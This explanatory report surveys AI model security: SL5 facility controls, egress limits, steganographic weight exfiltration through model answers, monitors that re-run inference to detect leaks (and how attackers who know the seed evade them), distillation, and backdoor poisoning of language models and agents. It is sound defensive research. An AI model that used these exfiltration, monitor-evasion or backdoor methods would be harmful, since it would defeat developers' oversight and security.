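Staff controls begin with screening (PS-3). Every position has one of five sensitivity levels, and everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the applicant and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

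Control PE-2(3) then lets only people at the highest level enter protected areas unescorted, and requires two of them to be present at all times. A visiting repair technician is therefore never alone with a server. Screening is the weak point, because a company can consult only the sources that the law opens to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 needs government help with vetting, and whether privacy law in states such as California and Illinois permits the monitoring they recommend.

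Control SC-29 guards against flaws in security products. Data travelling between two sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so an attacker who breaks the outer encryption finds only data that the other device has encrypted. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough to protect a long-distance link against a state. The draft therefore forbids direct network connections between enclaves and requires large transfers to be made on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

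Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, although they do not necessarily endorse all of it. It is still untested expert guidance. It allows a company's own security chief to certify the company's buildings, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may give less assurance than government accreditation. According to MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart is a mentor, her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI developers. The prototypes could show which requirements are workable.

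### Protecting know-how

A rival that learns how to make a model's weights may not need to steal them. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) extended RAND's scale to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, two years of progress amounts to three halvings, so a rival that stole two years' worth of insights could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power.

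Know-how is much harder to contain than a file. It exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of it fits in a few lines of code or a short conversation. An egress limit that delays the theft of a terabyte for months would let those few lines through in a fraction of a second. Employees also reveal insights accidentally in conference talks or casual conversation, and departing engineers still remember how the model works after the company cancels their passwords.

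Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated human espionage and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. These ratings are again judgements, but they suggest that better computer security alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

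The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. If a company with 40 researchers splits its training method into four parts and teaches each part to ten of them, a spy who recruits one researcher gets a quarter of the method rather than all of it. But someone working on one part may never hear of an idea from another part that would have solved their problem.

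The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, make this separation increasingly strict. ISL1 and ISL2 consist largely of established company practices, such as sharing information only with people who need it. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, an insider-threat programme and divided networks. ISL4 and ISL5 can require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

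Weights reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a developer that wants to protect its insights has to secure its weights as well. It can still choose different security levels for the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

### Can a company withstand a top-priority state operation?

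Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Nevo, RAND's lead author, has since argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not close the gap alone. No existing facility, Nevo writes, can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against such an operation. A developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that do not. Nevo therefore proposes government-owned data centres that companies would help to run, at a cost of tens of billions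 of dollars. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of its own project, developers are unlikely to reach SL5 by default before AI can automate AI research.

The main objection to SL5 is that it would slow research. Thiergart, who leads the task force, accepts much of this objection. She said in her talk that US government clearances take too long for the industry, that strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and that leading engineers would refuse to move to remote data centres. AI companies also employ many foreign nationals whom they could not replace. She listed as an open question whether a company could keep running its models at all under SL5.

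Nevo proposes developing the tools and facilities now and deciding later whether to use them. Developing them does not in itself slow research. But a developer cannot recall stolen weights, so switching to SL5 later would not protect models that a state has already copied. The developer would also have to accept the slowdown when its lead was most valuable and the competitive pressure that Nevo describes was strongest.

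The SL5 draft reduces the burden differently, by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclaves and letting most research continue outside them. This is more convincing for a model that stays inside the company. Selling access to the model requires connecting it to customers, and RAND says that doing so at SL5 needs further research, including work on new hardware with a very restricted interface.

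Thiergart also argues that stronger defences would make attacks far more expensive, even if they could not stop every one. That is a good reason to pursue many of the measures whether or not SL5 proves achievable. A state can run only a limited number of top-priority operations, and it would have to use one of them against a developer that can resist OC4 attacks.

Ordinary security testing cannot settle the dispute, because commercial testers lack a state's tools and legal powers. Nevo suggests quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. A successful attack would identify a specific gap to close. If an attack failed, that would be the best evidence available that the defence works, though another state might know a method the American agencies don't.

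## Slowing and detecting weight theft: calculations and laboratory tests

A page of text takes up about three kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the terabytes in a leading model's weights. A limit on outgoing data, set close to what customers need, can therefore slow a theft and give the owner more time to notice it. The extra time depends on how far the thief can compress the weights and how much stolen data can pass as normal answers.

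### Egress limits

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" egress limits, which restrict the flow of outbound data, on the systems that hold its weights. Unusually heavy outbound traffic can reveal a theft, which security systems can then block. The company expected to make the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights out before being detected, even after taking over much of its network.

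In its full report on these safeguards, Anthropic described the limits as more experimental than its more than 100 other new controls. To set the limits, staff had to work out what data was leaving internal systems, which also helped them detect attacks. The company said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits were a step in that direction. The report is a company's account of its own defences, and it does not give the size of the limits. The safeguards were not meant to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

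Thiergart and colleagues intend the hardware limit in their SL5 draft to hold even if nobody detects the attempted theft. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and the draft standard calls for other controls where it isn't. A developer can save bandwidth by moving systems that need a lot of data inside the protected enclave, or by processing results there and sending out only what people outside need.

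A company with millions of customers cannot lower the limit on outgoing data very far, because it has to send them answers, but it could compress those answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model on the receiving side to predict the text, so the sender transmits only what that model cannot predict. Ordinary compression shrinks text to about a third of its size, and earlier methods based on language models reach about a tenth. Asking the model for a shorter version of the answer before compressing it reduced the figure to about 3%. At that rate, the company could cut the limit to about a thirtieth and make a theft take about 30 times as long, although customers would receive a rewritten answer.

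The same researchers also tried sending only ten bits per answer. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempted a problem, put ten yes-or-no questions to the larger Opus and then revised its answer. On grade-school mathematics, this fixed 23% of the problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model could solve. But Haiku fixed 19% when it answered its own questions, and on harder competition mathematics it did better without Opus (11% against 7%). Most of the improvement seems to come from letting Haiku think again, and ten bits are not yet a substitute for sending the answer.

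### Estimating how long a theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculated how long a thief would need to get a model's weights out of a server. They assume that the thief has already broken into the server and can read unencrypted weights there, which encrypted accelerator memory is meant to prevent. They also assume that the thief cannot carry out a disk and that the owner inspects all outgoing traffic. The thief therefore has to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers to accounts the thief controls, a technique called steganography.

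The number of days needed is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the model, E is the output each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues call c the compression ratio and describe it as a reduction in size. But the formula multiplies by c, so c must be the fraction of the file left after compression, which is consistent with their estimates setting it to 1/32.

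If the owner has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ

Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte, and a thief has 10,000 accounts that each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, or about ten pages. If a tenth of that text can carry hidden data, the thief gets 30 megabytes a day and needs about 33,000 days, or 91 years, to copy the whole model. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 cuts this to about 2,100 days, and a factor of 100 cuts it to about 330. If the owner has a 1% chance of catching the thief each day, a theft lasting 330 days succeeds about 4% of the time. If the daily chance is 0.1%, it succeeds about 72% of the time. Better detection can therefore matter as much as a lower egress limit.

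Brown and colleagues also estimated inputs for a model roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights. They allowed the thief up to 200,000 accounts and assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The table shows the results calculated from their inputs for different kinds of output.

| What each account receives per day | Time without compression | Time with 32× compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
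| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output matters even more than compression. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, with a narrow connection between them. The servers holding the language model's weights would then send out only that model's output, even when customers receive video.

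These inputs are order-of-magnitude guesses, and the weakest assumption is that the chance of detection is fixed. A thief who uses 200,000 accounts is presumably easier to spot than one who uses ten, but the formula assigns both the same daily risk, so the shortest times are probably too favourable to the thief.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model still has to work quickly. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with more training. Brown and colleagues tested how much further a thief could therefore compress a model.

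Brown and colleagues mainly tested Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model whose weights normally take 16 bits each. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text used in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, roughly the score expected from guessing, so the ability came from the compressed weights. They report this as 16× compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14.

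Heavier compression did more damage. At 0.58 bits per weight, or about 28×, the score fell to 48.4%. The time estimates use 32×, which is more compression than the tests showed to be nearly harmless. The larger Qwen2-7B lost more than nine points at only 7×, but the researchers retrained it on a twentieth as much text, which may explain the difference.

They also suggest, by extrapolation, that a thief could compress Llama-3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, by 160×. The compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but the researchers did not run full evaluations of how well the model still worked. If larger models are easier to compress, the most valuable models would be the least protected by their size. However, companies often run models at 8 bits per weight or fewer, and a thief who starts from an 8-bit file gains only half as much from compression.

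An owner should probably plan for theft to be at least 14 times faster than the size of the weights suggests. Under an egress limit of 10 gigabytes a day, stealing 1,000 gigabytes would then take about a week instead of 100 days.

### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. One was to train a model so that its weights have fewer patterns that compression can exploit. This made compression 3–10% less effective, so a theft that took 330 days would take at most about 363.

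Another defence was to keep rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces copied on different days shouldn't fit together. But the researchers showed that a thief can bring these pieces back into a common form. In their experiment, they made a single recovered layer usable again with little further training. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, but they concluded that this defence is insufficient on its own.

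The researchers preferred forensic watermarks. The owner makes tiny changes to selected weights in each copy of a model, in a secret pattern that records when and where that copy was in use. If a copy turns up elsewhere, the owner can look for the pattern and learn which server leaked it. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the watermark's bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message.

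A watermark does not prevent theft, and the owner can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights, which may never happen if a state runs the model in secret. Brown and colleagues did not test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. The fine-tuning in their test was also very light compared with the 1 billion tokens they used to repair a compressed model, so a watermark might not survive the kind of theft they describe. It is still worth adding because it takes little effort.

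### Checking answers for hidden data

An owner can also check the model's answers for stolen data. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the server should pick the same tokens again.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a server has altered its answers. The model's owner logs every prompt, answer and seed. A second, better protected server re-runs a random sample and flags any token that an honest server would be unlikely to choose. This second server can check a finished answer in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating it again.

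The owner can check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does, because 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 0.99.

A re-run rarely matches exactly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the server picks. The checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief could hide data among them.

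Rinberg and colleagues calculated a limit on how much data a thief can hide in a model's answers. If the checker would accept k different tokens at some position, the thief can convey at most log₂ k bits there. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the checker accepts only one token at 980 positions and two at the other 20. The thief can then hide at most 20 bits. Without the checker, a thief choosing freely from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens could hide 16 bits per position, or 16,000 in total, so the checker cuts the capacity to about 0.1% of that. The limit holds whatever method the thief uses, which makes it more useful than a filter trained to recognise known tricks.

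The researchers tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion weights), the checker left a thief less than 0.5% of the original capacity, which the researchers describe as a slowdown of more than 200×.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The lower figure is probably the intended one, since a chart of the results marks its axis in percent. With 500-token answers, a 1% rate would wrongly flag five tokens per answer, while a 0.01% rate would wrongly flag one token in every 20 answers.

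Rinberg and colleagues write that stealing a 1-terabyte model through "1000Gb" of daily traffic would take about one day without the checker and more than 200 days with it. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the checker. The one-day figure is correct if they meant gigabytes, and the checker slows the theft by the same factor either way.

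That slowdown is relative to a thief who can use all of the outgoing traffic, but the thief in the earlier example could use only a tenth of it. Reducing that share from 10% to 0.5% slows the theft by 20×, so it would take about 6,700 days instead of 330. This estimate is rough because the two papers measure the hidden share differently, but it is safer than multiplying the 330 days by 200.

The guarantee depends on several trust assumptions:

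- The checking server runs its code correctly and does not itself provide a way to leak the weights.
- The log records every message exactly as it left, and nobody can alter it later.
- Attackers can neither predict nor influence which messages the owner checks.
- Attackers cannot choose or influence the seeds.
- Every answer matches a request, and the weights have no other way out, such as a developer's laptop, a stolen disk or the timing of answers.

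The last assumption is very demanding, given the 38 attack vectors RAND identified. Rinberg and colleagues accept that their method is not enough on its own. They also describe the seeds inconsistently. In the main threat model, outside attackers can set them, but the appendix says the guarantees weaken sharply if attackers can manipulate the randomness. An owner should follow the appendix and not let users choose seeds.

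### From flagged tokens to an alarm

Even a very low error rate produces many false flags on a busy service. At a rate of 0.01%, 250 honest answers of 200 tokens each would contain about five wrongly flagged tokens. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many flags should trigger an investigation.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, developed a way to combine the evidence from many answers. Their monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose that 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor might multiply the score by 5.5 after an answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after an answer without one. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is

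0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. The monitor raises an alarm at 200. Four suspicious answers in a row would take the score from 1 to 915, but the chance that honest traffic ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. The real monitor sets its multipliers from earlier answers and averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch. After allowing for errors in estimating the honest rate, the researchers put the total risk of a false alarm at no more than 1%.

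They tested it on four models with simulated streams of 250 answers, and it raised no false alarms. When the attacker did not know the seed, it detected every theft, typically after 6 to 14 answers. For comparison, they set Rinberg's method to raise an alarm at the first token in its most serious category. With that setting, Rinberg's method flagged 98–100% of the honest streams and missed every theft by attackers who did not know the seed.

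An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to detect, because they could imitate ordinary rounding errors. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every stream that leaked about 0.026 bits per token, but only 6% of those that leaked 0.010. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected none, even at 0.030 bits per token. That model produces more large mismatches in honest use, which makes leaks harder to distinguish.

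A leak this slow is of little use for stealing weights. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking even a model compressed to 10 gigabytes would take about 2.7 trillion tokens, which the 10,000 accounts in the earlier example would need more than a century to collect. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights could then decrypt it. Owners should keep such keys off the servers that answer customers, because neither egress limits nor these checks can reliably contain something so small.

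The monitor's baseline for normal behaviour also has to come from honest traffic, and its guarantee may fail if customers' requests or the software change. The evidence so far comes from a small group of researchers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both of these detection papers, and both came out of the MATS training programme. A test by an outside team on a large commercial service would add a lot to this evidence.

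### Copying a model through its interface

Some attackers send a model ordinary requests and use its answers to reconstruct part of it or to train an imitation, so they don't need to break into the server.

Exact reconstruction has worked only on limited targets. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that recovered all the weights of a simple classifier, and a 2024 attack in which Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a commercial language model. That layer turns the model's internal calculations into scores for each possible token. The 2024 attack showed that some of a model's weights can be recovered through its interface, but a thief with only that layer can't run the model.

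Distillation is the more practical threat. An attacker collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Anthropic reported distillation campaigns in 2026, so this is a current problem for developers. Brown and colleagues note that the imitation usually performs much worse than the original. It can still reduce the original's commercial value, and it may be good enough for a competitor that would otherwise need to produce its own training data.

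The checks described above do not help here. The attacker needs only the text that every customer receives, so the server's output is unaltered and a re-run will match it.

Rinberg and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests each user can make and how many varied answers they can get from the model. But attackers can easily evade per-user limits with fake accounts. If each account can make 1,000 requests a day, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can make a million, so the owner also needs to verify the identity of heavy users. These checks also slow weight theft, because a thief with a tenth as many accounts needs ten times as long.

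A model's owner can also limit the detail its interface reveals. Some interfaces show the probability of each possible token, which helps an imitator much more than the chosen token alone. The owner can round these probabilities, add noise to them or remove them, and can restrict settings that control how varied the answers are. Some honest customers use the probabilities to judge how confident a model is, so altering or removing them makes the interface less useful to those customers. Rinberg and colleagues recommend these measures but did not test how much they slow distillation. No such measure can stop distillation completely while the model still gives useful answers.

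## Securing training and user data: poisoning and extraction experiments

A model's answers can reveal the data it learned from, and anyone who can add to that data may be able to change the answers. An organisation therefore has to protect its data from people who want to read or alter it. The fullest official advice is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The advice is voluntary, and it came out before most of the experiments that now test it.

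### The ten practices

The agencies list ten practices, which the table groups by aim.

| Aim | Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Use reliable sources and track provenance | Prefer authoritative sources, and record where data came from and every later change |
| Integrity | Verify data in storage and transit | Compare hashes to find alterations |
| Integrity | Sign revisions | Sign the original data, and have whoever changes it sign the new version |
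| Integrity and confidentiality | Use trusted infrastructure | Process sensitive data in isolated environments that check every request |
| Confidentiality | Classify data and control access | Sort data by sensitivity and match the protection to the class |
| Confidentiality | Encrypt data | Cover data in storage, in transit and during processing |
| Confidentiality | Store data securely | Use devices whose encryption modules meet the US standard FIPS 140-3 |
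| Confidentiality | Use privacy techniques | Mask personal details, add calibrated noise, or train without pooling the data |
| Confidentiality | Delete data securely | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them |
| Oversight | Assess risks continually | Repeat the assessment as threats and incidents change |

Most of these would appear in any company's security policy. A firm should classify its files early, because it can't decide which files to encrypt or who may open them until it knows which are sensitive.

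### Building and checking a provenance record

The agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger, which is a list that people can add to but can't change unnoticed. One common way to build it is to chain the entries together with hashes. If eₙ is the newest entry and H is the hash formula, the ledger stores

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Each entry records the hash of a data file and who changed the file, when and why. That person then signs hₙ. At Tarnwick, the first entry might cover the tenant records as exported, the second the removal of duplicates, and the third corrections to some misfiled repairs.

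Suppose someone later alters the second entry to hide a change. That changes h₂, so it no longer matches the value that went into h₃, and every later hash is wrong too. To avoid detection, they would have to recompute all the later hashes and forge the signatures. An administrator who holds everyone's signing keys could do that, so Tarnwick should also send the latest hash every week to an outsider, such as its accountant.

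Before each training run, a program recomputes the chain, checks the signatures and compares each file with its recorded hash. If the database fails its check, the agencies tell developers to abort the training and audit the whole database. They also want developers to store each edited item as a new entry, so the earlier version remains available for comparison.

An append-only ledger can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, and the agencies accept that some old material may have to be deleted. A firm can keep the records outside the ledger and store only their hashes in it. But a thief could guess a phone number, hash it and see whether the result matches a stored hash. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the record.

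A ledger, like a digital signature, can't show that a record was trustworthy when it was added. If Tarnwick hashes a malicious email the day after it arrives, the hash will still match years later.

### Poisoning datasets from the web

Many image datasets consist of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker can exploit this delay by buying expired domains and changing what their addresses return. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public datasets. They bought several domains from each dataset they studied, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned.

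To test whether so little poisoned data could affect a model, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The replaced images made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

Their other attack targeted Wikipedia. Many developers train on its regular snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. A vandal who knows roughly when an article will be copied can edit it just beforehand, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate doesn't account for the blocks and rate limits that would probably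 keep an attacker below that figure.

Maintainers can defend against the expired domains by publishing a hash of each original image, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. However, websites also resize and re-encode images for innocent reasons, which changes the hash. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their originals, so a strict check would have discarded about 62% of the available images. The maintainers of six datasets adopted such hashes after the researchers contacted them.

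Hashing a Wikipedia snapshot would not help, because the malicious edit is already in it, but holding each article longer would give volunteers more time to revert the edit. Carlini and colleagues calculated that holding each article for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%.

The rest of the web has neither a trusted original nor a community of editors. The agencies suggest trusting a claim or caption only when it appears on many different sites, and advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they cannot check.

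### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models were harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

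The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments with other kinds of poison, in which a model's sensitivity varied with its size and with how far its training had progressed.

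An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would reach a model. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the quality filters. The overall chance is

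0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which commenting software could manage.

That estimate may overstate what an attacker could achieve. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. 250 comments might therefore have much less effect. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and some sites would have blocked the software. They also tested only one developer's filters.

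They then trained small models on text that praised one brand over its rival. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the promoted brand from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned models shrank to less than three percentage points. The effect faded more in the larger models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to train them as agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. When the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, encountered such a path, it could issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's address. The backdoor was stronger in larger models.

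The researchers report a success rate of 92.7% for that agent, but they gave it 32 tries at each task and counted the task if any try succeeded. If every try had the same independent chance p, then

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

and p is only about 8%. That is still alarming for an agent that works all day. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rate over 32 tries was 10.5%, and when the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents it fell to 1.4%, in a single training run.

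The two studies differ too much for either to refute the other. One measured a mild preference between brands and the other measured a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues found that the style of the poisoned text mattered a great deal. Developers can't assume that clean fine-tuning removes whatever was in the original data.

Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find such a backdoor. The agencies suggest that a sudden change in a model's performance points to an attack, while a slow decline is more likely to be drift, a natural change in the data the model receives. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models showed no sudden change. They scored within one point of clean models on general tests because the tests did not contain the trigger.

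### When clean data strengthens the poison

When only a few examples are poisoned, one of the agencies' remedies is to add clean data until it outnumbers them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can make the problem worse.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists to the training data, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The model fine-tuned on all the lists gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

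Clarke and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which a simplified version makes clear. Let a be how strongly the model associates German with number lists, and b how strongly it associates German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poison teaches only that

a + b = 1

Training may put nearly all of this on a, in which case the model shows no sign of German in ordinary conversation. Training on the clean lists then sets a = 0, which leaves b = 1, so the name alone triggers the behaviour.

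The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. When they mixed in clean examples, the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The models were small and the datasets were deliberately constructed. But the clean data that most strengthened the poisoning was of the same kind as the poisoned data, without the trigger, and Tarnwick's eight years of clean tenant records would fit that description.

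This also weakens the case for testing a suspicious batch of data separately, since a batch that is harmless alone may plant a backdoor when combined with the rest of the data. Filtering is unreliable too. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language model judge. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, because these looked like ordinary mathematics problems. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that work on the data, in some cases giving the defender full knowledge of the attack, and concluded that poisoning can survive them.

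### Poisoning a retrieval database

Many applications keep their documents in a database instead of training a model on them. For each question, they search the database for relevant passages and place those passages in the prompt. An attacker who adds a document to the database can change the answers at once, without any training.

An attacker needs to plant very little text, because the assistant reads only the passages that the search ranks highest for each question. Suppose Tarnwick's database holds 200,000 passages and the assistant reads the top five. One planted passage is 0.0005% of the database, but if it ranks in the top five for "What is our bank account number?", it is 20% of the passages the assistant reads for that question.

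Hu and colleagues cite AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that planted a backdoor through an agent's memory or retrieval database. They note that such attacks assume access that an ordinary web user lacks, but that assumption is unsafe at many companies. If Tarnwick's assistant searches the shared mailbox, anyone who can email the firm can add text to the assistant's database.

Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3*, recommend limiting who can write to such a database as strictly as who can read it, checking uploads, and logging every change. This guidance comes from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and is based on expert judgement, not experiments. Tarnwick could apply it by storing incoming mail separately from its own policies and using only the policies to answer questions about payments. Staff can remove a bad document from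 a retrieval database in seconds, whereas removing a bad record from a trained model may mean training it again.

The table matches each attack with the measures most likely to stop or limit it.

| Attack | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing images on expired domains | Hashes from the time of collection | Hashing the files only after download |
| Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot | Delaying the snapshot for review | Hashing the finished snapshot |
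| Planting comments or documents on websites | Leaving out user comments and unknown sources, and restricting what the finished agent can do | General tests of the model's ability |
| Contributing bad examples to a fine-tuning set | Vetting contributors, and tracing their examples through the ledger | Relying on added clean data or anomaly filters |
| Altering records already in storage | A signed ledger and restricted write access | Encryption, if the culprit holds the key |
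| Adding a document to a retrieval database | Restricting and reviewing uploads | Checking the model's training data |

### Getting training data out of a model

An attacker who wants to extract memorised training data can type the beginning of a likely record, such as "The tenant of Flat 6 owes", and let the model continue, or collect thousands of answers and search them for details that look real. If a model reveals a particular record once in 10,000 answers on average, an attacker has about a 10% chance of seeing it after 1,000 requests and about a 95% chance after 30,000. Limits on requests therefore protect training data as well as model weights.

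Some attacks recover less than a full record. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Confirming that it was can be damaging in itself if the dataset lists, say, tenants facing eviction. Model inversion uses patterns in a model's output to infer details of its training data.

Poisoning and extraction can also be parts of one attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* concerns an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to a shared fine-tuning set to extract proprietary data. The filters in that study failed, so confidentiality is at risk too. A company that pools data with partners has to consider what their contributions might train the model to reveal.

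The simplest protection is to leave out sensitive details. The agencies recommend masking, which replaces them with realistic invented ones, so that the model learns how a rent dispute usually goes without learning anyone's name. Masking works well for fields such as bank details but is less reliable for free text, because "the violinist above the bakery" identifies a tenant without naming her. In federated learning, several organisations train on their own data and share only the resulting model updates. Each organisation keeps its raw records, but the combined model may still memorise some of them.

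### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one record, and let M be a random procedure, such as a training run, that takes a dataset and produces an output. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

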